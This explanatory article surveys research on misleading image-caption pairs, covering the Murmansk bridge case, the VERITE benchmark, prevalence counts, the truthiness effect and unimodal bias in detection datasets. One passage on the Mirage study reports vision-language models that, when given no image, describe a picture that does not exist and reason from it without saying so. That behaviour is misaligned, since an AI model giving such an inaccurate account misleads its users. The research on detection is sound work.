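# Fake posts whose image and caption are each plausible but mislead together

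## How a genuine picture and a plausible caption mislead together

A post can deceive readers by pairing a genuine photograph with a plausible caption, so that together they suggest something false that neither would suggest alone. Researchers class such posts as multimodal misinformation, where a *modality* is one channel of a post, either the image or the text. These posts are hard to detect by machine because the falsehood lies in the relation between the two channels, and *unimodal checks* examine only one. A forensic program that searches the image for traces of editing finds none, and a program that searches the text for suspicious wording may find nothing either.

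### One wrecked bridge, three pairs

In early May 2022, during Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Facebook users shared a photograph of a wrecked railway bridge and said it was in Russia's Kursk region, near the Ukrainian border. The photograph was real, but Atienza (2022) reported in *FACT CHECK* that it dated from 2020 and came from Murmansk, more than a thousand miles from Ukraine. Kulkarni (2022), in *False*, traced it to the same collapse. The caption was plausible because a bridge in the Kursk region had partly collapsed on 1 May, amid reports of sabotage, so people following the news had reason to expect such a picture.

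*VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023), a test set for detection software, includes three image-caption pairs based on the case. The first is the photograph with its true caption, which places the collapse near Murmansk in June 2020. The second is the same photograph with the false caption, which moves the collapse to 2022 and ties it to the war. The third is the true caption with a photograph of a bridge in Chile, found by searching Google for "collapsed railway bridge".

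| Pair | Photograph | Caption | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pair | Bridge near Murmansk | The bridge collapsed near Murmansk in June 2020 | Nothing |
| Miscaptioned image | Bridge near Murmansk | The bridge collapsed in 2022, during the Russia-Ukraine war | The caption is false |
| Out-of-context pair | Bridge in Chile | The bridge collapsed near Murmansk in June 2020 | The photograph shows another bridge |

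A *miscaptioned image* is a genuine image with a false caption. An *out-of-context pair* combines a true caption with a genuine image of a different event from the one it describes. A fact-checker could confirm the caption and authenticate the image, and the post would still be misleading.

The wording of a caption can determine which type a post is. The Facebook users wrote that the picture showed the Kursk bridge, which made their post a miscaptioned image. If they had written only "A bridge in the Kursk region partly collapsed on 1 May", the caption would have been true and the post would have been an out-of-context pair, but most readers would still have believed that the picture showed that bridge.

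### Three relations between caption and picture

The bridge pairs share one kind of fault, but captions can go wrong in other ways. Three relations between image and caption need separate names, because a detector that handles one well may be useless against another.

In a *visible contradiction*, the caption conflicts with something anyone can see in the picture, such as an object, a colour or a number. If the photograph of the wreck were captioned "The bridge near Murmansk, still standing after the flood season", readers could spot the contradiction without knowing anything about Murmansk.

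In a *context mismatch*, the caption gives the wrong place, date, person or event for the picture, and the error may not be visible in the picture. Both misleading bridge pairs are examples. Buckled track lying in a river looks much the same in Murmansk, Kursk or Chile. A road sign or a uniform sometimes identifies the place, but often the picture has no such clue.

In a *misleading implication*, image and caption agree, and together they suggest something false. Suppose someone photographs a supermarket's bare bread shelves at seven in the morning and writes "Bread shelves in Leeds, 7 a.m. today". The place and time are correct, and the shelves really were bare. But if the shop restocks at eight every day, the post still misleads readers who infer a bread shortage, even though the caption contains no error to correct.

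People who write about these posts often describe a "contradiction" between image and text, but for context mismatches that word can mislead. The Murmansk photograph already existed in 2020, which contradicts the 2022 caption, but nothing visible in the photograph does. A person or a program could examine the post indefinitely without discovering that the photograph is that old.

*MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026), the most recent attempt to classify such posts, makes a similar distinction. It merges earlier classification schemes into a list of 25 mechanisms, refined against posts from X, formerly Twitter. A post is labelled "mismatch" when it makes a factually wrong claim about an image's content or context, and "slanted" when it identifies the image correctly but draws a misleading conclusion from it. These labels roughly correspond to context mismatch and misleading implication,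 but each is broader. "Mismatch" also includes errors that a viewer might see, such as a concert passed off as a protest. "Slanted" also includes plain exaggeration, as in the paper's example of a post falsely announcing that Apple and Google had banned the chatbot DeepSeek on all devices, when the restriction covered only parts of Europe.

Some real posts are hard to classify. In 2025 an X user posted "Yemen is READY!" above a photograph of a Houthi military parade from September 2023. The caption gives no date, so strictly speaking it gets no date wrong, but the reader assumes the photograph is current. Borenstein and colleagues classed the post as mismatch, though one could argue for implication. Even experts often disagree about such choices. When two of the researchers independently labelled 100 posts with their own taxonomy, they chose the same mechanism in 65.2% of the cases they compared,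 and the same sub-type in 56.8%. Any score for how well a machine tells these categories apart should be read with this disagreement in mind.

### How software compares a picture with a sentence

Much of the work on detecting such pairs relies on CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, always of the same length. Its developers trained it on a vast number of captioned pictures from the web so that the lists for a real pair would be similar and those for a mismatched pair would be different. The version that Papadopoulos and colleagues used produces 768 numbers for each input.

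Each list works like an arrow in a space with 768 directions. If a picture and a sentence deal with the same subject, their arrows point in nearly the same direction. *Image-text similarity* is a score for how close the two lie, usually the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles and unrelated.

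The calculation is short with two numbers in place of 768. If the Murmansk photograph is (4, 3) and its true caption is (3, 4), the top of the fraction is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, each arrow has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A caption about a wedding cake might be (−3, 4), which gives −12 + 12 = 0 and a similarity of 0. If the false caption, about a bridge destroyed in the 2022 war, is (12, 5), its arrow has length 13. The top is then 48 + 15 = 63, the bottom is 5 × 13 = 65, and the similarity is 0.97.

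So the false caption scores a little higher than the true one. These coordinates are invented, and real scores for matching pairs tend to be much lower, but the problem is real. The score measures shared subject matter, and both captions describe a wrecked railway bridge, which is what the picture shows. Unless the place or period has a distinctive look, the score doesn't reflect when or where the photo was taken.

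A *vision-language model* (VLM), such as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini or Google's Gemma 3, takes images and text together and answers in text. Usually, an image encoder, often a relative of CLIP, converts the picture into lists of numbers that a language model processes alongside the words. A user can ask whether a photograph shows a bridge destroyed in the war and get a verdict with reasons. The model can also use general knowledge, so it might recognise a famous bridge or notice a sign in Spanish on the Chilean one. It has much less information to use for the Murmansk photograph, unless that picture was in its training data or someone supplies *evidence*, meaning material from outside the post, such as an earlier publication of the image.

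### How common these posts are

*AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey that researchers at Google ran with several fact-checking organisations, provides one large count based on professional fact-checkers' work. Over two years, 83 trained raters reviewed 135,838 English-language fact checks from 166 websites, the latest from November 2023. They accepted each fact-checker's verdict and recorded what the false claim relied on. In recent years, about 80% of the claims relied on some kind of media. For roughly 46,600 claim-image pairs, the raters also recorded how the image was used to support the false claim.

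Dufour and colleagues use the term *context manipulation* for pairing an image with a false assertion about "what an image depicts, its origin or its nature". They distinguish it from *content manipulation*, in which someone alters or synthesises the pixels, and from images that merely carry a false claim as text. Context manipulation was the most common of the three at every point for which they had enough data. Simple methods, especially context manipulation, still made up the majority when the survey ended.

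The category is wider than context mismatch. Raters could record a false date, place, identity or circumstance, but about 40% of context manipulations fitted none of these. In more than half, the false context was printed on the image itself, so the caption was part of the picture. The sample has limits, most of which Dufour and colleagues state themselves. It covers only English-language claims that a fact-checker chose to take up. Many links to the original posts no longer worked, and the researchers suspect that the more harmful posts disappeared sooner. Raters also could not record that an image was synthetic if the fact-checker had failed to notice it.

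The survey's end date matters most. It stopped in November 2023, only months after AI-generated images, previously rare among fact-checked claims, began to rise steeply that spring. Such images now appear routinely when news breaks. In January 2026, for example, the British charity Full Fact debunked a viral picture of Nicolás Maduro being led from a plane, one of many such cases that *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) draws on.

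Synthetic pictures have apparently not replaced reused ones on X. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected posts that users had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's system for attaching corrections to misleading posts. Their data run from January 2021 to January 2026.

| Type of post | Images (66,135) | Videos (86,131) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine media in a misleading context | 60.2% | 75.6% |
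| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

These shares combine five years of data, so they don't show the rise in AI-generated images. The researchers counted 1,524 for 2023, 3,822 for 2024 and 5,520 for 2025. Even so, genuine media in a misleading context remained the largest group. AI-generated images' share of the most viral 1% of image posts averaged about one and a half times their share of all image posts, while miscaptioned images were slightly underrepresented among the most viral posts.

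Keyword rules and a vision-language model assigned the labels, and a manual check of 100 miscaptioned images agreed with 92% of them. The notes themselves are less certain, because Community Notes reaches a verdict only when raters from different political camps agree, and only 28.4% of the miscaptioned image posts had a note that reached one. For the rest, the classification depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the note.

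Borenstein and colleagues sorted 26,979 image posts, also from Community Notes and over the same five years, and got a different order. "Slanted" was the largest category, with more than 7,000 posts, followed by "decorative", for images that play no part in the deception, and then "mismatch". The most likely reason for the difference is that Chrysidis and colleagues had only three categories, so a genuine photograph with a slanted reading would almost have to be labelled "miscaptioned". If so, their 60.2% includes both context mismatches and misleading implications. Borenstein and colleagues also used a VLM for labelling, and judged 79.3% of its labels correct in a sample they checked.

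When the researchers ran the same procedure on 3,629 fact checks from AMMEBA, "mismatch" dominated. Fact-checkers may well prefer such cases because an earlier copy of the photograph is conclusive, whereas a slanted reading is open to argument. All of these counts start from posts that somebody had already flagged, so they support the claim that context mismatch is the main subject of visual fact-checking but don't measure its share of everything people see online. They also suggest that misleading implication is more common than fact-checkers' archives indicate.

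Several posts about recent conflicts closely follow the pattern of the Murmansk bridge. In 2025 an X user reported that Pakistan claimed to have shot down an Indian Rafale jet near Bahawalpur, and added a photograph of burning wreckage. Borenstein and colleagues cite the post as an example; the photograph came from the crash of an Indian MiG-29 in Rajasthan in September 2024. Unaltered video can mislead in the same way. During fighting that involved Iran, posts presented footage of a bridge as a missile strike on the King Fahd Causeway, which links Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. Full Fact, in *Footage doesn't show attack on the King Fahd causeway*, used reverse image search to trace the clip to an attack in October 2022 for which Ukraine later claimed responsibility, and The Quint identified the bridge as the one over the Kerch Strait to Crimea. There were no credible reports of a strike on the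 causeway.

### Why a photograph helps a false claim

A false claim about a bridge in Kursk could be posted without a picture. Psychologists have spent more than a decade measuring how adding a picture affects belief, starting with pictures that provide no evidence for the claim. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) give a typical example in which the statement that the liquid metal inside a thermometer is magnesium appears next to a photograph of a thermometer. The photograph doesn't show which metal is inside, yet people who see it are more inclined to say the statement is true. Psychologists call this the *truthiness* effect, after the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes from the gut.

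Experiments published in 2012 established this effect. Ninety-two students in New Zealand, and then 48 in Canada, saw the names of celebrities one at a time, half of them with a photograph of the person at work. Some students judged the claim "This famous person is alive", and others judged "This famous person is dead". Photographs made both groups more likely to answer "true". A picture of a politician at a podium cannot be evidence both that he is alive and that he is dead, so the students were not simply inferring the answer from the image.

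The size of the effect varied a good deal, with a partial eta squared of 0.05 in New Zealand and 0.19 in Canada. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in people's answers that the photographs account for, after setting aside the other factors in the design. The effect came mostly from unfamiliar names, and for well-known names it was too small to distinguish from chance. In another experiment, with 54 students, a short written description of the celebrity worked about as well as the photograph (0.17 for the two together). In the last experiment, 70 students judged trivia, such as whether macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches, and the photographs again had a modest effect (0.09).

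A few written words can make a claim more believable, as a photograph can, which counts against the idea that people believe captions because they trust cameras. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues also count against it. Anything that made a claim easier to process made people more likely to accept it, and anything that made it harder had the opposite effect. They found no support for the idea that people mistake the photograph for evidence.

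*The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reports that the effect also lasts beyond the moment of judgement. SARMAC's *JARMAC Editor's Choice* (2019) summarises later work in which Elise Fenn and colleagues tested the effect in a simulated social media feed. Participants rated how much they believed, liked and wanted to share general knowledge statements. All three ratings were higher when an uninformative photograph accompanied the statement, whether the statement was true or false.

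The effect does not appear in every setting. Bogart, Loftus and colleagues, in *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, added photographs to a standard memory experiment in which people pick up false details about an event afterwards. People still absorbed the false details, but the photographs did not increase "true" responses. *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* also links the effect to the context in which people judge claims. The effect seems real, moderate in size and dependent on the setting.

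Unlike the picture of a thermometer, which is irrelevant to the claim beside it, a picture of a wrecked bridge looks like proof that somebody wrecked a bridge, and it would be proof if the caption were true. The truthiness experiments explain why even an irrelevant picture makes a claim more believable, especially when readers know little about the subject, as most do about railway bridges in northern Russia. They do not measure how much a seemingly relevant photograph adds, but research on disinformation comes closer to doing so. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that people rate a false claim as more credible with an image than as text alone. Written rebuttals lower that credibility, but the version with the image remains more credible.

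## Why checking the image or the caption alone fails

A written rebuttal only partly undoes the effect of a picture, so it would be better to catch misleading pairs early. Some existing tools examine pictures and others examine text. Nearly all of them would detect nothing wrong in the Murmansk bridge post, and most would be correct about the half they examine.

### What each check returns for the bridge

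Manipulation forensics looks for traces of editing, such as a patch whose noise or compression differs from its surroundings. AI-image detectors look for statistical traces that image generators leave. Nobody edited or generated either bridge photograph, so even a perfect tool of either kind would flag neither, whatever the caption.

Actual detectors make many mistakes. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) tests them on 600 AI-generated or edited images that could support claims about public events, and on 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. All ten visual detectors did worse on this set than they averaged across eight other benchmarks. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors classified the image as real. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that detectors also raise false alarms on real photographs of degraded quality, and a picture that people have been reposting since 2020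 may well be degraded. Better detectors wouldn't help with the bridge, because the Murmansk photograph is genuine and a detector should pass it.

A newer approach records a picture's history instead of searching for signs of tampering. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes an open standard that lets a camera or an editing program attach a signed record to a file. The record can include when and where someone took the picture and which edits followed. It also contains a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that no longer matches if the picture changes even slightly. Software that opens the file checks that the hash still matches, that nobody has altered the record, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. In its explainer, C2PA acknowledges that this history can't by itself establish that the picture is truthful.

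The Murmansk photograph predates the standard and almost certainly has no such record. If it had one, the software would report the record as intact with either caption, because it doesn't check the caption. But the record would date the photograph to 2020, which would be excellent evidence against a caption about 2022 if someone compared the two. Attaching a record is optional, and anyone can strip it from a file, which is why the standard allows for invisible watermarks and fingerprint lookups that recover the record from online storage.

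A text classifier trained on the style of misinformation looks for signs such as outrage, exaggeration or sarcasm. It might well flag one Facebook post that Atienza quotes: "Oh no! A railway bridge in #Kursk region has collapsed", followed later by "What an unfortunate accident." The post is plainly sarcastic, but it would be just as sarcastic with a genuine photograph of the Kursk bridge, so its tone doesn't show whether the photograph is genuine.

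Text-only fact-checking compares the caption with what other sources report. This post would probably pass, because a bridge in the region had partly collapsed and the writer made no explicit claim about the photograph.

A text check can catch a false caption if the caption is specific enough. Anyone could refute "The railway bridge over the Kola river near Murmansk collapsed in May 2022" without seeing a picture. The fact-checking organisation Logically Facts found a Russian news report of that collapse from 1 June 2020, and a ministry statement that blamed snowmelt and high water. "This bridge collapsed in 2022, during the war" is much harder to refute, because the words fit the Kursk bridge. A text check can't catch a true caption on the wrong picture. Every source that confirms the Murmansk collapse also confirms the caption above the picture of the Chilean bridge, so checking the text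 more thoroughly only makes the checker more confident in the misleading post.

The table shows what each tool should return for VERITE's two misleading bridge pairs if it works perfectly.

| Check | Murmansk photograph, false caption about 2022 | Chilean photograph, true caption about Murmansk |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation forensics | No editing | No editing |
| AI-image detector | Real | Real |
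| C2PA validation | No record, or an intact one | No record, or an intact one |
| Text classifier | Depends on the tone | Depends on the tone |
| Text-only fact-check | False, if the caption identifies the bridge | True |

### Why neither half contains the answer

A small calculation shows why better image tools and better text tools would not close the gap between them.

The photographs of the Murmansk bridge and the Chilean bridge can each be paired with either of two true captions: a railway bridge collapsed near Murmansk, or a railway bridge collapsed in Chile. Suppose the four possible pairs are equally likely.

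| Photograph | Caption | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Murmansk (0) | Murmansk (0) | True (0) |
| Murmansk (0) | Chile (1) | Misleading (1) |
| Chile (1) | Murmansk (0) | Misleading (1) |
| Chile (1) | Chile (1) | True (0) |

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This equals 1 bit for a fair coin, where p is ½, and 0 bits when the answer is certain. Two of the four pairs are true, so the uncertainty about the post is 1 bit before anyone looks at it. Someone who sees only the Murmansk photograph still has two possible rows of the table, one true and one misleading. So p is still ½, the uncertainty is still 1 bit, and the photograph has provided 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The same is true of the Chilean photograph and of each caption. Someone who sees the photograph and the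 caption together has only one possible row, so the uncertainty drops to 0 and the pair has provided 1 bit.

Computer scientists call this pattern *exclusive-or*, where the result is 1 exactly when the two inputs differ. A program that sees only the image or only the caption gets 50% of these pairs right on average, however sophisticated it is. An image-only program, for example, gives a photograph the same answer with either caption, so it is right with one and wrong with the other.

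Adding the scores from an image tool and a text tool doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the system gives each photograph and each caption a suspicion score, and flags a pair when the sum exceeds a threshold t. For the system to classify all four pairs correctly, the two misleading pairs must each score above t, so their total must exceed 2t. The two true pairs must each score t or less, so their total can't exceed 2t. But the two totals are equal, because each includes both photographs and both captions once. The system can therefore get at most three of the four pairs right unless it also examines how each caption relates to its photograph.

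*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) had already used this design to study hateful memes. For example, "love the way you smell today" is friendly on a picture of roses but mean on a picture of a skunk. Annotators looked for *benign confounders*, which are minimal replacements of a hateful meme's image or text that make it harmless. A text-only classifier labeled 62.8% of the test memes correctly. Averaging the scores of a text model and an image model raised this only to 63.2%, as expected from the argument about sums. The best model that processed image and text together reached 69.5%, and human annotators reached 84.7%.

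The text-only classifier could beat 50% because the test was only partly balanced. Memes that combined a harmless image and harmless text into a hateful message made up 40% of the test, but harmless memes that reused a hateful meme's words made up only 20%. A text-only model could therefore misclassify that 20%, classify the rest correctly, and score 80%.

The bridge calculation also assumes that the viewer knows which bridge the photograph shows, which is often untrue in practice. If the viewer can tell only that it is a wrecked railway bridge, the two photographs are effectively the same input, and the image-caption pair provides 0 bits. If the scenery lets the viewer name the right bridge 80% of the time, the viewer's verdict on the pair is also right 80% of the time. That leaves H(0.8) = 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the pair provides only 0.28 bits. At 95%, it provides 0.71 bits.

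An earlier publication of the photograph, with a place and a date, would bring the total up to 1 bit. A better method of combining the image and text could not supply the missing fact, because neither contains it. So there is a limit to how accurate a detector can be on many context mismatches if it sees only the post.

### How one-sided models scored well anyway

On several widely used datasets, models that saw only the image or only the caption matched or beat models that saw both. If the image and caption are each plausible on their own, such models should do little better than chance on a test of misleading pairs. The explanation is *unimodal bias*, a flaw in a dataset or model that lets the answer be predicted from one modality alone.

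| Dataset | One modality | Image and text | What gave the answer away |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMU-Twitter | 83.7% (image) | 79.7% | Altered pictures, each repeated with many tweets |
| COSMOS | 72.6% (text) | 61.8% | Claims that are false whatever the picture |
| TamperedNews, one split | 96% (text) | 76% | Names swapped at random |

The VMU-Twitter dataset comes from a 2016 challenge on verifying multimedia posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the same kind of network did better on it when trained on the image alone than on the image and the tweet together. Many of the pictures are doctored, so the deception is in the image itself. The training data also contain 16,440 tweets but only 410 images, or about 40 tweets per image, which encourages a model to rely on the image and ignore the text. When the researchers gave a trained model one picture with three different captions, it labeled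 all three pairs true.

The gap of four percentage points is less reliable than it looks, because the 1,090 tweets in the test data share only 104 images. The gap amounts to about 44 tweets, roughly the number that would share four images. It still persisted, at 81.0% against 76.7%, when Papadopoulos and colleagues stopped using the test data to choose the models' settings, a practice some earlier studies appear to have followed.

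*COSMOS* (Aneja, Bregler and Nießner, 2021) excluded altered images to concentrate on the misuse of real photographs. This avoided VMU-Twitter's main problem but not the equivalent problem in the text. The test set has 850 true pairs from news outlets and 850 misleading ones from the fact-checking site Snopes. Papadopoulos and colleagues sampled 200 pairs and, using Snopes's categories, classed 48% as false claims and 52% as miscaptioned images. One false claim, that dead people had turned up to vote, came with a picture that was related to the theme but played no real part in the deception.

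Papadopoulos and colleagues call such cases *asymmetric* misinformation because either the image or the caption is misleading on its own. A false claim comes with a loosely related picture, or a doctored picture comes with a caption that repeats what it seems to show. These posts mislead people too, and platforms have good reason to look for them. But a text-only detector is the right tool for a false claim about dead voters, and an image-only detector is the right tool for a doctored picture, so a test full of such posts doesn't measure whether a model can relate a picture to its caption.

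Text-only models had an advantage on COSMOS only when their training captions included falsehoods that people had written, or true captions with the names swapped. Models trained on true captions with the wrong pictures had no false text to learn from, and they scored between 45% and 53% on COSMOS with any input. The clue in the test set therefore distorted the results only when a model had learned to use it, making that model look like the best detector.

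TamperedNews contains a subtler clue in the names. Müller-Budack, Theiner and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Analytics for Real-world News using Measures of Cross-modal Entity Consistency*, replaced names in the text of 72,561 illustrated news articles with random names of the same type. In one of their tasks, a system receives a picture and must choose between two versions of the article. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, trained BERT, a language model, on the names alone. On a split with swapped outdoor locations, it chose correctly 96% of the time, against 76% for the original system, which used the pictures.

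Random swaps leave names that don't belong together. An article that mentions the Kola river, the city of Murmansk and then Lisbon looks odd even without the photograph. On another split, where the replacement people shared the original's country and gender, the text-only model got 90% and the original system 93%. The two systems differ in design, so these gaps don't measure how much the pictures help, but a score of 96% without pictures shows that the task doesn't require them.

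### How VERITE closes the shortcuts

Papadopoulos and colleagues built VERITE, the test set with the three bridge pairs, to remove these clues. They started with fact-checks of miscaptioned images from Snopes and Reuters, and excluded verdicts such as "false claim", "satire" and "scam". They took the image, the false caption and the true caption from each article. They dropped a case as asymmetric if the false caption didn't misrepresent something about the image. They kept digital art and AI-generated pictures only if the makers hadn't meant to mislead and someone else had later misrepresented the pictures.

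The researchers then rewrote the captions. Fact-checkers use words such as "supposedly" and "allegedly" when they repeat a false claim, and a model can learn to treat those words as a sign that a caption is false. The researchers removed these words, corrected the spelling and grammar, and gave each false caption the same sentence structure as its true counterpart. They also opened the captions with phrases such as "An image shows", so that the words refer directly to the picture.

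The substitute pictures for the out-of-context pairs came from the same kind of search that had found the bridge in Chile. The finished set has 338 true pairs, 338 miscaptioned images and 324 out-of-context pairs.

The most important remedy is *modality balancing*, which pairs each original image once with its true caption and once with the false one. Each true caption likewise appears once with its own image and, in nearly every case, once with a substitute. A model therefore can't determine from the Murmansk photograph alone whether the caption beside it is true, or from the Murmansk caption alone which bridge the photograph shows.

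The balancing is only partial, though. Each false caption and each substitute image appears once, always in a misleading pair. A text model that identified every false caption could label the 338 pairs containing them correctly, call all the others true, and get 67.6% of the 1,000 pairs right without using the images. An image model that identified every substitute could reach 66.2%, compared with 33.8% for labelling every pair true.

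The models that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested scored well below those ceilings. Their best network scored 52.1% with both image and text. With the same training data, it scored 43.7% from text alone and 34.8% from images alone. VERITE therefore does remove the advantage of models that use only the image or only the text, although a text score ten points above constant guessing suggests that some false captions can still be detected without the image.

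Even the best network did not do well on this test, which is free of shortcuts. It recognised 70.7% of the true pairs and 52.2% of the out-of-context pairs, but only 33.4% of the miscaptioned images, so it missed two thirds of the type that the original fact-checks were about.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested models without the balancing, by splitting VERITE into two yes-or-no tests. In the first, models had to tell true pairs from miscaptioned images. Each image still appeared twice, but each caption appeared only once. The best text-only model scored 64.8%, while the corresponding model with both inputs scored 58.4%. In the second, models had to tell true pairs from out-of-context pairs, and nearly every caption appeared in both groups. Text-only models scored around 50% or below, and the best model with both inputs scored 72.7%.

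A model that relies on one-sided clues, such as a sarcastic tone or a suspicious source, will miss a soberly worded caption on the wrong photograph, because those clues only correlate with deception. Its score on an unbalanced test won't reveal this weakness. Balancing arguably makes a test less realistic, since real posts do carry such clues. A platform that wants to catch as many misleading posts as possible has good reason to use them.

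### The same problem in newer tests

A recent set of Nepali posts shows how easily such a clue can return. *NepOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) contains 545 items, each with a picture, a true caption and a misleading one. As in VERITE's true and miscaptioned pairs, the pictures are balanced across the two labels but the captions are not. A text-only model scored 94.65 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to true and misleading pairs, while the best model with both inputs scored 94.56. When Khatiwada swapped the test pictures or replaced them with black squares, at most one of the latter model's 228 predictions changed.

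The clue was largely punctuation. Of the true captions, 97.8% ended in a full stop or a danda, the vertical stroke that closes a Nepali sentence, compared with 10.8% of the misleading ones. Calling a caption true only if it ends in one of those marks would be right about 93.5% of the time across the dataset. Khatiwada had copied most captions word for word from fact-checks, without rewriting them as VERITE did.

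After Khatiwada removed all punctuation and retrained the models, the text-only score fell to 73.9 and the combined score to 72.6. Caption length may explain part of the remaining performance, since the true captions averaged 108 characters and the misleading ones 72. Khatiwada interprets the scores as measuring how well models tell captions apart, and recommends that anyone publishing such a test also report results for text-only models and for simple rules about caption style.

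A score for a whole dataset doesn't show which pairs are at fault. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, tried to find them automatically. One of their three measures borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides the proceeds of cooperation fairly among the players. Here the players are the image and the text. A correct answer is worth 1 point from one modality and 2 points from both, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. The image's share is

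φ(image) = ½ [V(image) + V(both) − V(text)]

where V is the number of points for each input. Suppose a model gets a pair right from the image alone and from both, but wrong from the text alone. The image's share is ½ (1 + 2 − 0) = 1.5 and the text's is ½ (0 + 2 − 1) = 0.5, so the measure classes the pair as biased towards the image. If neither modality suffices alone but both together do, each gets 1 and the pair counts as balanced.

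The measure can miss pairs that should be removed when cleaning up a test. If the image alone and the text alone each give the right answer, the shares are also 1 and 1, so the pair counts as balanced even though a model could solve it without comparing the two.

The other two measures use the model's internal attention and an estimate of cause and effect, and a vote decides the final label. The vote agreed with human annotators on 79.3% of 300 pairs from Fakeddit, a large collection of Reddit posts, and on 83.3% of 300 pairs from MMFakeBench, a synthetic test set. But the annotators had labelled about three quarters of the pairs in each sample as balanced, so a program that always answered "balanced" would have scored about 75%. When Lin and colleagues replaced the underlying detectors one at a time, agreement fell in all six runs, to as low as 60%, and only one run beat the program that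 always answered "balanced". The method might help with a first pass through a dataset, but it can't yet replace human checks.

People may also disagree about bias. Lin and colleagues' annotators found a quarter of their Fakeddit sample biased towards one modality. Papadopoulos and colleagues judged about 45% of their own sample of 300 to be asymmetric, mostly because of manipulated images, and only about 14% to fit their definition of a misleading pair. Most of the rest were memes and visual jokes. The difference is probably partly because the two groups asked different questions, since a manipulated image can be the source of a deception without being easy to recognise as fake.

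Large vision-language models can pick up clues that no human auditor would notice. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy, though this includes lucky guesses. On the general benchmark MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 got 48% right without images and 76% with them. Random choice among four options would give 25%, so GPT-5.1 scored about 23 of its 51 points above chance without images.

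Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The researchers chose a base model released a year before the benchmark, so it was unlikely to have memorised the answers. The trained model had apparently learned patterns in how the benchmark's makers wrote the questions.

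None of these benchmarks deals with misinformation, so their percentages don't carry over to misleading pairs. But the risk applies to any test built from public fact-checks, including VERITE. If a model was trained on much of the web, its training data may include the Snopes or Reuters fact-check of a false caption. The model could then reject the caption from memory. A text model that had memorized all of those articles could reach the 67.6% ceiling.

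The usual test for this problem is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this test underestimates the problem. GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when they told it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. When they didn't mention the missing image, models often described a picture that didn't exist and reasoned from it, and their explanations gave no sign that they had received no image.

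Asadi and colleagues' remedy is to run every model without images, delete each question that any model gets right, and compare the models on the rest. Only about a quarter of the questions remained in the three benchmarks they cleaned. On a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter evidently removes too much, because it also deletes questions that a model got right by luck or would have answered properly from the image. They therefore advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning, not to measure any model's visual ability.

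## How subtly mismatched pairs are built for tests

Asadi and colleagues removed easy questions from a finished test, but designers can also control difficulty earlier, by choosing how the picture and caption in each false pair relate to each other. A model that catches a cat captioned as a car may miss a Chilean bridge captioned as a Russian one. Training a detector takes thousands or even millions of examples, so designers usually make false pairs automatically from true ones. They swap whole captions at random, replace the names in a caption, search for a picture that resembles the right one, or have a model generate the picture or the caption.

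### How pictures and captions can relate

Media scholars classified how pictures and captions relate long before anyone built such tests. Kruk, Lubin and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Text and Image*, adapted some of their categories to 1,299 Instagram posts. One scale compares literal meanings. A selfie at a waterfall has a *minimal* relation to the caption "selfie", a *close* relation to a caption that names the waterfall and mentions the crowd, and a *transcendent* relation to one that also recommends the hiking trails. Another scale compares what the picture and caption suggest. They are *parallel* if they independently convey the same meaning, *additive* if one amplifies or modifies the other, and *divergent* if they suggest conflicting meanings.

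A post can score differently on the two scales. Kruk and colleagues give the example of an image of a mother feeding her baby, captioned "My new small business needs a lot of tender loving care". The literal meanings barely overlap, but both suggest loving care, so the relation is additive.

Of the 1,104 posts they tallied, 115 (about 10%) were divergent. The most common kinds they saw were harmless, such as ironic jokes, memes and selfies with motivational sayings. A detector that treated every mismatch between image and caption as deception would wrongly flag many of these posts.

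Kruk and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the labels. They scored each one on how reliably it ranked posts with a given label above posts without it, on a scale where guessing scores 50. For divergent posts, the score was 69.8 from the picture alone, 72.7 from the caption alone and 77.1 from both. For parallel posts, adding the picture to the caption made almost no difference (64.3 before, 64.0 after). Using both the picture and the caption helped most when the two disagreed, although many divergent captions contained words that gave away the irony.

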